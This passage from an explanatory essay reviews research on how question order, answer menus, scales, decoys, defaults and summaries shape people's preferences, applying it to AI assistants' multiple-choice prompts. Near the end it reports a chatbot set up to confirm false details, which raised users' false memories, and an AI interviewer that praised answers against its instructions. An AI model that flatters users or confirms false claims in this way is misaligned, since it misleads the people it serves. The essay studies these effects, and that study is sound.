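A question can even determine whether people think something is worth having. In a follow-up, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely and colleagues asked some students whether they would pay to hear Ariely recite poetry and others whether they would listen if he paid them. Then they told everyone that the recital was free. About a third of the students asked about paying wanted to come, compared with fewer than one in ten of those asked about being paid. Few people have a settled view on an amateur poetry recital, and the students seem to have taken the question as a hint about whether they would enjoy it.

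### The order of silent questions

Query theory describes how people might construct a price or a choice from memory. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed it in 2007 to explain why people who own a coffee mug typically want about twice as much money for it as people without one think it is worth. They suggested that people silently answer a series of questions, such as "why would I want this mug?" and "why would I rather have the money?", and that owners and non-owners answer them in a different order. Economists usually attribute the gap to a dislike of losing things instead.

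Query theory holds that people construct a judgment by answering questions they ask themselves, one at a time. Earlier questions bring up more and richer answers than later ones, partly because attention runs out and partly because reasons on one side make it harder to think of reasons on the other. In Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers, the considerations that come to mind determine the answer, and query theory adds a reason why some come to mind first.

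To test this, Johnson and colleagues had people type their thoughts while they worked out a price, and scored whether the thoughts in favour of the mug tended to come before those against it. The score is the median position of the thoughts against the mug minus the median position of those in its favour, doubled and divided by the total number of thoughts. It is 1 if all the thoughts in favour come first and −1 if all the thoughts against come first. Owners averaged 0.62, and people choosing between the mug and money averaged 0.26.

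These scores alone could mean that people decide on a price first and then think of reasons for it, so Johnson and colleagues also controlled the order in which people listed their reasons. The price gap disappeared when owners had to first list reasons for preferring the money and non-owners first listed reasons for wanting the mug. Among people who owned nothing, changing the order alone created a similar gap.

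If an experimenter can do this by asking for reasons in a certain order, so can anyone else who asks questions. An assistant might ask the boot buyer, "When would waterproof boots be useful to you?" and then, "Is there anything that would put you off them?" According to query theory, she is more likely to choose waterproof boots than if the assistant had asked the questions in the opposite order. Neither question is leading, and together they cover both sides, so someone who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong. Reversing the order for half the users would reveal the effect and cancel it on average, but each user could still be influenced by the order they got.

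### How much was there before the question

Researchers agree on most of these findings but disagree about what they imply for preferences in general. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the best-known statement of one view, Slovic argued that people are particularly likely to construct a preference when the options are unfamiliar or involve a conflict between things they care about, and that the method of asking helps to determine the result. Two years earlier, Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic had compared a questioner to an archaeologist, who uncovers what is already there, and to an architect, who helps to build something that will stand up. They thought the architect was the better model for valuing things like a clean river.

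Preference reversal is the best evidence for this view because it appears even with clear questions, simple options and real money. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated their laboratory work in a Las Vegas casino and found that patrons also reversed their preferences, both on bets that favoured them and on bets that didn't.

Plott, who had tried to make the effect disappear, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people facing an unfamiliar task at first make impulsive and inconsistent choices. In a second stage, with practice, feedback and something at stake, they find out what they want and their choices become more stable. In a third, they also come to expect sensible choices from others. On this view, early answers are poor measures of a preference the person has not yet discovered.

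In 1996 James Cox and Grether published evidence that favours Plott. Collins and James note that Cox and Grether made reversals less common. People priced bets in repeated auctions, and after five rounds the prices generally agreed with the choices. List found something similar in 2003 among traders of sports memorabilia. Beginners were reluctant to swap an object they had just received for another of equal value, but experienced traders were not.

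Practice can also make people consistent without teaching them anything about themselves. Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight people bid against one another for the noise. Bids drew closer together within each group, but groups that started from 10 cents and groups that started from $1 were still far apart in the last round, even though the starting prices were arbitrary. Ioannidis and colleagues also found that valuations of the wine converged within groups that traded with one another, and more so in groups of eight than in pairs. Trading taught people what others would pay, which is useful to know but doesn't show them their own tastes.

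The evidence on stakes is similarly mixed. Real payments made reversals more common in Grether and Plott's experiment, and a tenfold increase in stakes left the effect of the social security number intact. But in the much larger pool of data in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, incentives are associated with weaker anchoring. The stakes in all these experiments were small, and most of the experiments are little help in understanding a decision as large as buying a house.

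Itamar Simonson gave another argument for pre-existing preferences in a 2008 article, *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* He thought that researchers had overstated how much people construct their preferences, because they mostly study choices in which context is likely to matter and pay less attention to stable tastes. He argued that people can also have inherent preferences for things they have never encountered, such as a kind of music or a gadget that nobody has invented, and discover them on first contact. The stable rankings of the wines and keyboards fit his view, as do the experiments in which random numbers had no effect on prices. But we often can't tell from someone's behaviour whether she had a dormant liking for something or formed the liking when she saw it. We can tell these explanations apart only if several quite different introductions lead people to the same liking.

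Baruch Fischhoff had already described the middle ground between these positions in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991). At one end he put the view that people have a ready answer to any clearly worded question, and at the other the view that they hold only a few basic values and must work out the rest. Between them are partial perspectives, on which people have stable, moderately detailed views that get them part of the way to an answer. Which view fits depends on the topic. People are more likely to have a ready answer when they have dealt with the matter before, when they have lived with the consequences, when those consequences are few and certain, and when the question comes in a familiar form.

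Fischhoff also considered what happens when a questioner misjudges whether people already have an answer. A questioner who wrongly assumes they do will record an improvised number as though it were exact. One who wrongly assumes they don't, and starts explaining and suggesting, may disturb a view that was already well formed. An AI assistant faces the same choice when it decides whether to ask a plain question or explain the options first.

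The experiments fit this middle position best. People already knew that they preferred the good wine to the ordinary one and how bad the noise was compared with missing a bus. They didn't have a dollar figure in mind, so they constructed one from whatever cues were available. Their prices could therefore be unreliable even though their tastes were not arbitrary.

### Liking something because one chose it

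If people form some preferences while choosing, the choice itself might change what they prefer. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had 225 female students rate household products such as a toaster and a portable radio. As a reward, he let each student keep one of two products he had selected for her. When the students rated the products again, they liked the chosen one more than before and the rejected one less, especially if their first ratings had been close. Brehm attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. In his account, a woman who has given up a good radio feels better if she decides it wasn't so good. Psychologists repeated this free-choice experiment in many forms over the next fifty years.

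In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the design produces this pattern even if nobody's liking changes. Suppose a woman's real liking is 6 for the toaster and 4 for the radio. People don't rate things perfectly, and on the first day she gives both a 5. Offered one of them, she takes the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her answers will on average be close to 6 and 4. The toaster has gone up about a point and the radio down about a point, so an experimenter would report that choosing changed her mind, when her choice only revealed a preference that the first ratings had missed.

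Chen and Risen proved mathematically that this follows whenever ratings are imperfect and choices depend at least partly on what people like. They also had people rate the items twice and choose only afterwards. The gap between the items people later chose and those they rejected still widened from the first rating to the second, though the choice hadn't happened yet and so couldn't have caused it. Brehm's result and the many studies that copied his design therefore aren't enough to show that choosing changes liking.

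Researchers have since used designs that avoid the problem. One is to compare the usual order with Chen and Risen's and attribute the difference to the choice. Another is to make the choice uninformative. In 2010 Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that they were choosing between holiday destinations whose names flashed up too quickly to read. The screen showed only meaningless characters, so the choices could not reveal existing preferences. People still rated a destination higher once they believed they had picked it, but not when a computer had picked it for them. A 2021 meta-analysis by Hadar Enisman and colleagues pooled 43 experiments with corrected designs and found an average effect of about 0.4 in Cohen's d, which is smaller than the older literature suggested but well above zero.

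When Sharot and colleagues had people rate destinations again two and a half to three years after a choice, the change in liking was still there, though only for choices people had made themselves. In their review of this research in *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) note that choosing changes preferences most often when they were weak or uncertain to begin with. A buyer with firm preferences can pick between two pairs of boots without her preferences changing much. A beginner who clicks on a picture of one pair because an assistant asked her to choose may like that pair a little more from then on, and if the assistant asks her again, her answer will partly reflect the first click.

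## Answer menus and defaults

Listing an answer can make people more likely to choose it. When Schuman and Presser asked Americans what children most need to learn to prepare them for life, 4.6% volunteered something like "to think for themselves". When the question came with a list that included those words, 61.5% chose them.

Researchers asked people what they most prefer in a job. One group answered in their own words, and another picked from a card with five answers. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reports the results.

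| Answer on the card | Picked it from the card | Volunteered something equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat less |
| Something not on the card | About 1% | Nearly 60% |

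Almost ten times as many people named advancement with the card as without it. But the card left out some common answers. Without it, 15.4% wanted pleasant or enjoyable work, 14.9% mentioned working conditions and 17.0% wanted to like the job or find it satisfying. Hardly anyone who saw the card gave these answers. Men seemed to value pay and advancement more than women did when people chose from the card, but not when they answered in their own words.

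An unsuitable list on the card might have been the only cause of the gap, so Schuman and Presser made a new list from the answers people had volunteered and repeated the experiment twice. The new list still covered only 58% of the answers people gave unprompted, and the shares for answers common to both versions of the question still differed. Pew Research Center found a similar difference after the 2008 presidential election. When voters heard a list of five issues, 58% said the economy had mattered most to their vote, compared with 35% of those who had to name an issue themselves.

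Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response Alternatives*, give several reasons why people answer differently when they choose from a list. Recognising an answer is easier than recalling one, so a list reminds people of things they care about but would not have thought of. Without a list, people also leave out what seems too obvious to mention, or what they aren't sure the interviewer wants to know. But they rarely give answers that are missing from a list, even when it includes "other".

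So neither 4.6% nor 61.5% is the true share of Americans who want children to think for themselves. The open question shows what comes to people's minds, while the list shows how they rank the options its author chose, which is more useful if those are the right options. Kalton and Schuman mention indirect evidence that a well-made list sometimes classifies people more accurately than their own words do. A beginner buying boots may find it helpful to see "width" on a list, but if the list omits it, an "Other" text box probably won't prompt them to mention it.

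### What a scale suggests about other people

When the answers form a scale, such as hours per day or price bands, people also use them as a hint about what is normal. *Response scales* (Schwarz, Hippler and two colleagues, 1985) describes an experiment in which 132 adults reported how much television they watched a day. One group's scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other's ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half ...". On the low scale, 16.2% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% on the high scale.

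Most people can't remember every evening they spent watching television, so they estimate. They assume the researcher knows roughly how much people watch and has put the average in the middle of the scale. Someone who considers herself an ordinary viewer then picks an answer near the middle.

This experiment can't show which scale produced more accurate answers. Toepoel, Vis and colleagues (*Design of Web Questionnaires*, 2006) repeated it with a Dutch online panel and added a third group, who typed in a number. In all, 2,393 people took part.

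| Question | Low scale | High scale | Typed a number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watches more than 2.5 hours of television a day | 22.0% | 53.6% | 52.1% |
| Attends more than 17 birthday parties a year | 25.6% | 44.6% | 39.4% |

For television, the low scale caused nearly all the distortion, presumably because about half the population fell under its last answer. Typed numbers are also estimates, so they are a better benchmark but not a perfect one. The scale mattered least for days spent on holiday, which people can more or less count. On the television question, it most affected people who scored low on two questionnaires about whether they enjoy thinking and tend to form opinions. Toepoel and colleagues had also expected less educated people to be more affected, but found no clear pattern.

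Besides biasing the hours people reported, the scales affected what people thought about themselves. In the 1985 experiments, people who had used the low scale later said that television played a bigger part in their leisure time. In the second experiment, with 79 employees, they were also less satisfied with the variety of things they did. They had ticked an answer near the top of the scale and seem to have concluded that they watched more than most people. Schwarz and Hippler describe a similar effect even among experts. Doctors were more likely to consider a symptom occurring "twice a week" serious when the patient had reported it on a low scale.

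The numbers printed beside the answers can have the same influence. A sample of German adults rated their success in life on 11 points from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a point from 0 to 5. When they ran from −5 to +5, 13% chose an equivalent point, from −5 to 0. People took 0 at the bottom of the scale to mean an absence of success and −5 to mean failure.

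Suppose an assistant asks the boot buyer how far she walks in a month. If the top answer is "more than 10 miles", she may conclude that she is a serious hiker. If it is "more than 100 miles", she may conclude that she barely counts as one. She then has that idea in mind when she answers the next question, which may be about how much to spend.

The order of the answers matters too, but usually less. Kalton and Schuman report that people reading a list have a slight tendency to favour the first answer. In four experiments where interviewers read the answers aloud, being first raised an answer's share by about two percentage points at most. Schwarz and Hippler think that readers give early answers more thought, which helps an answer only if they find it plausible. An early answer that a reader dislikes may do worse, because she has more time to find fault with it. These effects can cancel out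 across a sample, so order may affect individual choices even when the average effect is near zero.

Answer options also change how people judge the options near them. Germans rated various drinks as more typically German when vodka came before them on the list than when beer did. A similar effect occurs with products.

### An option nobody picks

Suppose a shop sells two pairs of boots, A and B, and buyers are evenly split between them. The shop then adds C.

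| Boots | Price | How long they last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | $90 | 400 miles |
| B | $140 | 700 miles |
| C | $160 | 650 miles |

B is cheaper than C and lasts longer, so nobody should buy C. Yet in many experiments, beginning with one that Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto published in 1982, adding a product like C made more people choose the one like B. Psychologists call this the decoy effect, or the attraction effect. It conflicts with standard economic theory, under which adding C can't raise the share of buyers who choose B.

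One explanation is that people judge a difference by comparing it with the range they can see. With only A and B, the $50 difference in price and the 300-mile difference in wear each cover the full range, so a buyer who cares equally about price and wear is undecided. With C added, prices run from $90 to $160, so the $50 difference covers only about 70% of the price range, while the 300 miles still covers the full range of wear. This makes B look better. The other explanation is that people like to have a reason for their choice. B is easy to justify because it beats C outright, while A doesn't beat either of the others outright.

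The compromise effect doesn't require an inferior product. If the shop replaces C with a $220 pair that lasts 1,000 miles, B becomes the middle option, which cautious buyers tend to prefer. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two cameras costing about $170 and $240, and half chose each. When they added a third camera at about $470, 57% chose the $240 one, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. Among people who chose one of the original two, the share choosing the $240 camera rose from 50% to 72%.

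Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin doubted that the decoy effect matters much outside the laboratory. In a long series of experiments reported in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), they found that it appeared mostly when numbers described every feature, such as a toaster oven's durability (7.2) and ease of cleaning (5.5). It usually disappeared when people tasted the drinks they were choosing between, or when a photograph showed the quality of a hotel room. In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that only 11 of their 91 attempts produced a reliable effect.

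Huber, Payne and Puto replied that nobody should expect the effect when buyers already know what they want or don't notice that one product is worse than another. Their reply is fair, but it means the effect is limited. The effect does seem to occur in the market for diamonds, which sellers describe almost entirely by weight and a few standard grades. Chunhua Wu and Koray Cosguner (2020) estimated from an online jeweller's sales that shoppers noticed a clearly inferior diamond only 11% to 25% of the time. When they did notice, the better diamond sold roughly two to three times as fast.

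A menu in a chat window is more like the diamond market than a tasting, because the user chooses from descriptions. An assistant that describes three laptops by price, weight and battery life gives the user the kind of description that produced decoy effects in the laboratory. It can create a decoy by accident. If it finds two good options and adds a weak one to fill out the list, the weak one will make whichever good option it resembles more attractive.

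### Defaults

The best-known experiment on defaults is in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003). They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to be a donor, 42% agreed to donate. When the default was to be a donor, 82% stayed donors. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% agreed to donate. So the "not a donor" default was mainly what moved people away from what they would have chosen without one.

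Johnson and Goldstein also compared organ donor consent rates across European countries. Between about 4% and 28% of people had consented in countries where they had to sign up, compared with between about 86% and nearly 100% in countries that presumed consent. Many people in the second group had probably never thought about it, and in many countries doctors still ask the family. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised actual donations by about 16%, far less than the difference in consent rates. Adam Arshad and colleagues (2019) compared 35 countries and found no reliable difference between the two systems in the number of deceased donors.

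Johnson and Goldstein proposed three causes. One is effort. Changing a default may mean finding a form and making up one's mind, and people put that off. Another is implied advice, because people may take the default to be what the state or the company thinks they should do. The last is the reference point. Once an option counts as what a person already has, giving it up feels like a loss, and losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. (Query theory, from the previous section, would add that people think of the default's merits first.)

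Effort can hardly explain the result of the online experiment, where people could change the default with a click. There is direct evidence that people treat defaults as advice. In 2006 Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein found that people willing to be donors tended to choose a donor default when they imagined setting the policy, and that other people inferred the policymaker's opinion from the default. If people take a default as advice, it should lose influence when they distrust whoever set it. Christina Brown and Aradhna Krishna (2004) found this among shoppers, who sometimes avoided a preselected option when they suspected the seller's motives.

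How a default influences someone depends on why she keeps it. A woman who leaves a box ticked because she is busy still wants what she wanted before, so a company that records the tick as her preference is recording response bias. If she takes the default as advice, it may help her form a preference or mislead her, depending on whether the advice is good and meant for someone like her. If the default works as a reference point, it has changed what she wants, at least while she thinks of the option as already hers.

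Defaults can also last when a lot of money is at stake. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had begun enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among employees hired earlier, who had to sign up. Many of the new employees also kept the contribution rate and investment fund that the company had picked for them. Few earlier employees had chosen that combination, so it's hard to see this as a clear preference for that fund.

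### How large the effects are on average

Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 experiments on defaults with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 in Cohen's d. If half of people would accept an option anyway, making it the default raises that share by about 27 percentage points, much more than most of the wording effects described so far. The results varied widely: some experiments found no effect, and in two, fewer people chose the option when it was the default. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices than on environmental ones, and larger effects when people saw them as advice or as the status quo.

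In 2022, researchers began to dispute whether published averages like this one can be trusted. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 440 results on nudges, which change how people encounter a choice but leave the options and prices alone. Examples include defaults, reminders and simpler letters. The average effect size was 0.43, and changes to the structure of the choice, such as defaults, worked better than giving people information. Mertens and colleagues also found signs of publication bias.

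Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data. They fitted many statistical models, each with a different assumption about which results go unpublished, and gave more weight to the models that matched the data better. The average effect fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. At 0.04, a nudge would move about two people in a hundred. They found the evidence inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice. They also stressed that effects varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average effect is close to zero.

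Including unpublished trials avoids the problem. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) obtained all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for governments. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted, such as signing up for a programme, by 1.4 percentage points. The average in comparable trials from academic journals was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which exaggerates effects more when trials are small.

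This doesn't show that defaults are weak, because few of the government trials changed a default; most changed a letter or an email. The pension and organ-donation results are too large for publication bias to fully explain. A reasonable reading is that defaults that take effect when people do nothing can be very powerful, while changes that only make an option look more attractive usually have small effects. The badges in assistants' menus are somewhere in between.

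### The menus assistants write

Claude's tool for asking questions, described at the beginning, allows two to four options per question. In early 2026, the tool description in the published source code of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, called for two or three mutually exclusive choices. The model had to put its recommended choice first and add "(Recommended)" to the label, and the program then added a free-text "Other". Copies of the instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, contain almost the same rule about recommendations, but it applies only if Claude recommends an option.

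So the position and the label both favour the same answer. In a terminal, that answer also takes the least effort, because the cursor usually starts on the first line and the user can accept it by pressing Enter. The label makes the advice explicit rather than implied.

This may be a good thing. A programmer who doesn't know which of three libraries is still maintained wants a recommendation, and an assistant that hid its opinion to stay neutral would be less useful. A recommendation is harder to justify when the question is about taste or how much risk someone is willing to take, where the assistant has no better information than the user. Neither set of instructions seems to make that distinction. A later section covers the further problem of shops that sell the top place on a list.

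Asking for mutually exclusive choices also leaves out middle answers. Many more people give a middle answer when a survey offers one. Kalton and Schuman review one series of experiments in which the increase was between 10 and 20 percentage points, and another in which it was between 15 and 49. When "a bit of both" isn't listed, people who would have chosen it mostly pick a side instead of volunteering it. A user can still type it under "Other", but if users behave like survey respondents, they seldom will.

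Training can hide the effects of answer menus from developers. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask clarifying questions before a long research task. They generated questions with several ready-made options, then created a separate practice dialogue for each option, in which the simulated user wanted that option. A model trained on such data gets little practice with people whose answer is missing from the list.

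Zheng and colleagues used paired options, each with its own downside. This format favors neither answer, but people still have to choose between two options that a model wrote.

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, tested a related effect in chatbot conversations with 1,100 people. The chatbot first asked about preferences in an unrelated area, such as music. It then described an imaginary decision with two options, and for some participants it presented one option as the status quo. In one scenario, people divided a road safety budget between cars and highways. The share choosing a 60–40 split was 14% when the existing split was 50–50, 23% when there was no existing split, and 51% when 60–40 was already in place. In another, a professor chose between two colleges. The share choosing the more prestigious one was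 53% when she worked at the other and 70% when she already worked there.

In the third scenario, about investments, the status quo had no reliable effect. Pilli and Nallur also expected people to stick with the status quo more after a tiring conversation, so half the participants first had to compare performers' fees and remember details about them. These people reported much more mental effort, but the status quo affected their choices about as much as everyone else's, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on tiring people.

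The decisions were imaginary, however, and the chatbot only told people what they already had, without recommending anything. This tests the effect of a reference point but not of advice. A user who sees "(Recommended)" beside an answer to a question about her own project may trust the assistant more than she would in an imaginary scenario, or she may be more careful because she has to live with the result.

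There appear to be no published field data on how often users take the answer that an assistant recommends. Ptacek's count of ChatGPT's shopping forms records which answers were ticked in advance, but not whether buyers kept them. The companies presumably have the logs, but the acceptance rate alone would not be enough to measure a recommendation's influence. If 70% of users take the recommended answer and 60% would have chosen it without the label, the label has changed the choice of 10 users in 100. To measure this effect, a company could leave the label off for a random share of users and, independently, shuffle the order of the options. It could then check how often each group later undid the choice.

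## AI interviewers that lead and confirm

A question's wording can also influence people less visibly than a "(Recommended)" label, by including a claim that they take in while thinking about something else. The best-known evidence for this concerns memories rather than preferences. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, using a different verb for some students. The average estimate was about 41 miles an hour among those who heard "smashed" and about 32 among those who heard "contacted".

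Loftus and Palmer considered two explanations, which resemble response bias and preference change. A student who couldn't decide between 30 and 40 might choose one because of the verb, without remembering the crash any differently. Or the verb might make her remember a more violent crash. To test this, they showed another 150 students a film of a pile-up. They asked 50 how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked 50 the same question with "hit", and didn't ask the rest about speed. A week later, they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 32% of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 14% of the "hit" group and 12% of those not asked about speed. The groups were small, so these figures are rough, but the verb seems to have affected answers to a different question a week later.

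It is less clear what happened to the original memory. In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that misleading information need not overwrite it. In their experiments, people saw a man with a hammer, for example, and then read an account that mentioned a screwdriver. When they had to choose between the two, many chose the screwdriver. But when they had to choose between a hammer and a wrench, they did as well as people who had read nothing misleading. So the suggestion may have filled a gap in their memory, or they may have trusted the account over what they remembered, without their memory getting any worse.

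### A police chatbot that agrees

Loftus also worked with Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) on *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, a study of what happens when a chatbot asks the questions. They showed 200 people, recruited online, a silent security video of an armed robbery in a shop. After a few minutes of Pac-Man, 150 of them answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the video, five of which contained something false. One was about a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

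Fifty people answered the questions on an online form, and 50 answered the same questions from a chatbot. Another 50 answered a chatbot running on GPT-4, which also commented on their answers. The control group skipped this stage. Everyone then rated how sure they were that they had seen various things, including the five false details. A week later, 194 of the 200 people repeated the ratings.

| Who asked the 25 questions | False details accepted the same day | False details accepted a week later |
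| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody (control group) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These percentages are the average share of the five false details that people in each group accepted. People who talked to the commenting chatbot accepted 1.82 of the five on average, compared with 0.54 in the control group. Chan and colleagues sometimes describe the 36.4% as a share of users, but it doesn't measure how many people formed a false memory.

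The control group accepted about one false detail in ten without being misled, so each method's effect is its difference from that group. On the same day, the commenting chatbot added about 26 percentage points and the online form about 11. A week later, they added about 16 and 9, mainly because the control group's memory had got worse. By then, the difference between the commenting chatbot and the form could have been due to chance. People who had talked to the commenting chatbot were still more confident in their false details than the control group, averaging 1.12 compared with 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 3.

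The form and the scripted chatbot used the same words and gave similar results, so moving the questions into a chat window seems to matter little. GPT-4's comments added about another 10 points on the first day. Chan and colleagues had instructed it to tell people that their answer fitted the evidence if it matched either the truth or the false detail, and usually to add particulars. When one person agreed that there had been a camera where the robbers left the car, the chatbot confirmed it, added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle, and praised the person for noticing.

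The chatbot also contradicted people who had doubts. One person wasn't sure that any of the robbers had a tattoo. None did, but the chatbot replied, "Your response does not coincide with the records we have", and the person later reported having seen a tattoo.

The 36.4% therefore shows what a chatbot can do when it is set up to mislead people and introduced as a police chatbot, not how often ordinary assistants mislead anyone. Some people may also have said yes without remembering a car or a tattoo, because of deference to the police or the agreement bias common in opinion surveys. The ratings a week later are better evidence, since nobody was confirming anything by then, but people may have been repeating their first answers.

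### What carries over to preferences

The researchers could count errors because the video shows how the robbers arrived. A preference may have no true answer to check against. Suppose an assistant asks the boot buyer whether she would like her waterproof boots in brown or grey, and praises her choice of brown. She may want waterproof boots from then on, and no recording can show that she is mistaken. So we can't convert a rate of false memories into a rate of distorted preferences.

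Misleading questions probably work on buyers the same way they work on witnesses. Each question is about one thing and assumes another. A buyer comparing colours has little reason to question the waterproofing, just as a witness trying to remember a camera has little reason to question the car. The effect of confirmation probably carries over too, because someone who has just heard that she chose well has less reason to reconsider.

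Some preferences also depend on memories, which can be true or false. If an assistant asks, "How badly did your last pair leak?", the buyer may come to remember her old boots as leaky even though they kept her feet dry. Her preference for waterproof boots would then be reasonable but based on a false belief. Asking her again in neutral words a week later might not reveal the problem, because she might still hold that belief. Someone would have to remind her of the facts, for example by showing her the review she wrote at the time.

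Experiments on choice blindness suggest that people can be misled about their own wishes more easily than one would expect, even though nobody knows those wishes better than they do. They might still be harder to mislead about their wishes than about a stranger's car.

### Defending an answer one did not give

People show choice blindness when they don't notice that they were given something other than what they chose. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Otherwise they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes mentioning features that only the wrong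 face had, such as earrings.

Preferring one face to another is a matter of taste, and two similar faces may be easy to confuse. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested moral opinions instead. They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with statements on a clipboard, then used a hidden slip of paper to reverse the meaning of two of them. When the participants reviewed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own. About half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said.

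The experiment closest to an AI assistant summarizing a user's views took place during the Swedish election campaign of 2010. Hall, Johansson, Strandberg and colleagues asked 162 voters for their views on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing blocs. While each voter filled in the form, the experimenter secretly prepared a copy with some answers moved to the other side, then swapped the two. The experimenter asked the voter to explain some of the answers, and combined all the answers into a score that placed the voter on the left or the right. Voters corrected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% of voters accepted the false score. When asked again how they intended to vote, many had moved towards the other side or become less certain.

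That shift happened within minutes, but in 2018 Strandberg and colleagues published two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, that tested what happened later. They asked participants political questions, then showed them their answers with some altered. One group only had to check the answers, and the other also had to explain them. Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same issues again a week later, both groups had moved towards the false answers, and the group that had explained them had moved considerably further. Under the definitions in the first section, this counts as preference change, at least for a week. There seems to be little evidence about longer periods.

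The basic finding has held up well, though many of the experiments come from the same Swedish group. In 2020, Strandberg, Johansson, Hall and others reported that American voters who had favoured Clinton or Trump in 2016 mostly accepted altered answers that made them look neutral.

In 2017, Andrés Rieznik and colleagues published an independent test in Argentina with less clear results. People there also accepted altered answers to political questions, but their voting intentions didn't change. They were also less confident in the altered answers they accepted than in their real ones, which suggests that some of them half-noticed the change or didn't want to make a fuss. People generally seem to accept false accounts of their opinions, but how much this changes what they do later may depend on the country, the election, or how firm their views were beforehand.

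An assistant that begins with "From what you told me, you want..." can accidentally misstate a person's preferences, as these experimenters did deliberately. The boot buyer clicked on "fully waterproof", and the assistant's summary added wet mountain trails. Most such mistakes are smaller than a reversed opinion, so she is probably even less likely to notice them. If the assistant then asks which mountains she has in mind, she has to explain a wish she never expressed, and the 2018 experiments suggest that explaining it makes it more likely to last. It would be safer for the assistant to check the summary before asking anything that depends on it.

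Checking has limits too. People whose only task was to check their answers still missed about half of the alterations. Unlike them, the buyer can scroll up to her original answer, but she loses that advantage if the assistant stores only the summary and uses it again next month. Researchers don't seem to have published a choice blindness experiment using an assistant's own summaries, though it would be easy to run one by inserting errors of different sizes and counting how many users correct them.

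### Which rules AI and human interviewers break

Interviewers in social research have long had rules against leading and confirming. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2024) gave the same rules to GPT-4 and to student interviewers. Interviewers should not suggest or judge answers, and should ask a follow-up question when an answer is surprising or unclear. From time to time they should also restate the respondent's answers, mostly in the respondent's own words, and ask whether they have understood correctly. An assistant that summarizes what a user has said should check its summary in the same way.

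The interviews were about politics and democracy and took place in a university seminar on survey methods, with only five conducted by the AI and six by humans. Two research assistants recorded which rules each turn broke. They counted 72 violations per AI interview and 64 per human interview, a small difference for a sample of this size. But the AI and human interviewers tended to break different rules.

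| Rule | Share of violations by the AI | Share of violations by humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restate answers and check them | 6% | 94% |
| Ask follow-up questions when needed | 88% | 12% |
| Don't judge answers | 67% | 33% |
| Don't suggest answers | 25% | 75% |

The AI's judgments were mostly praise. It told one respondent, for example, that her definition of politics was "quite insightful". Chan and colleagues had to instruct GPT-4 to confirm what people said, but here the AI did so against its instructions. Chan and colleagues mention sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to give answers that match the user's beliefs rather than the truth, as a likely reason why confirmation from chatbots is a wider problem. Praising a definition of politics is much milder than confirming that there was a car when there wasn't, but it shows the respondent which kind of answer gets praise before she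 answers the remaining questions.

The humans' suggestions are closer to what we usually mean by leading. An interviewer who sees someone struggling with a question may offer an example to help, and the person then gives that example as their answer. So replacing human interviewers with AI might reduce one source of influence and increase another. The percentages are shares of the violations, not of the questions, so they don't show how often either kind of interviewer made a suggestion. One of the students who watched the AI interviews wrote that the AI didn't seem neutral and "even adds points to the argument", while another didn't notice this.

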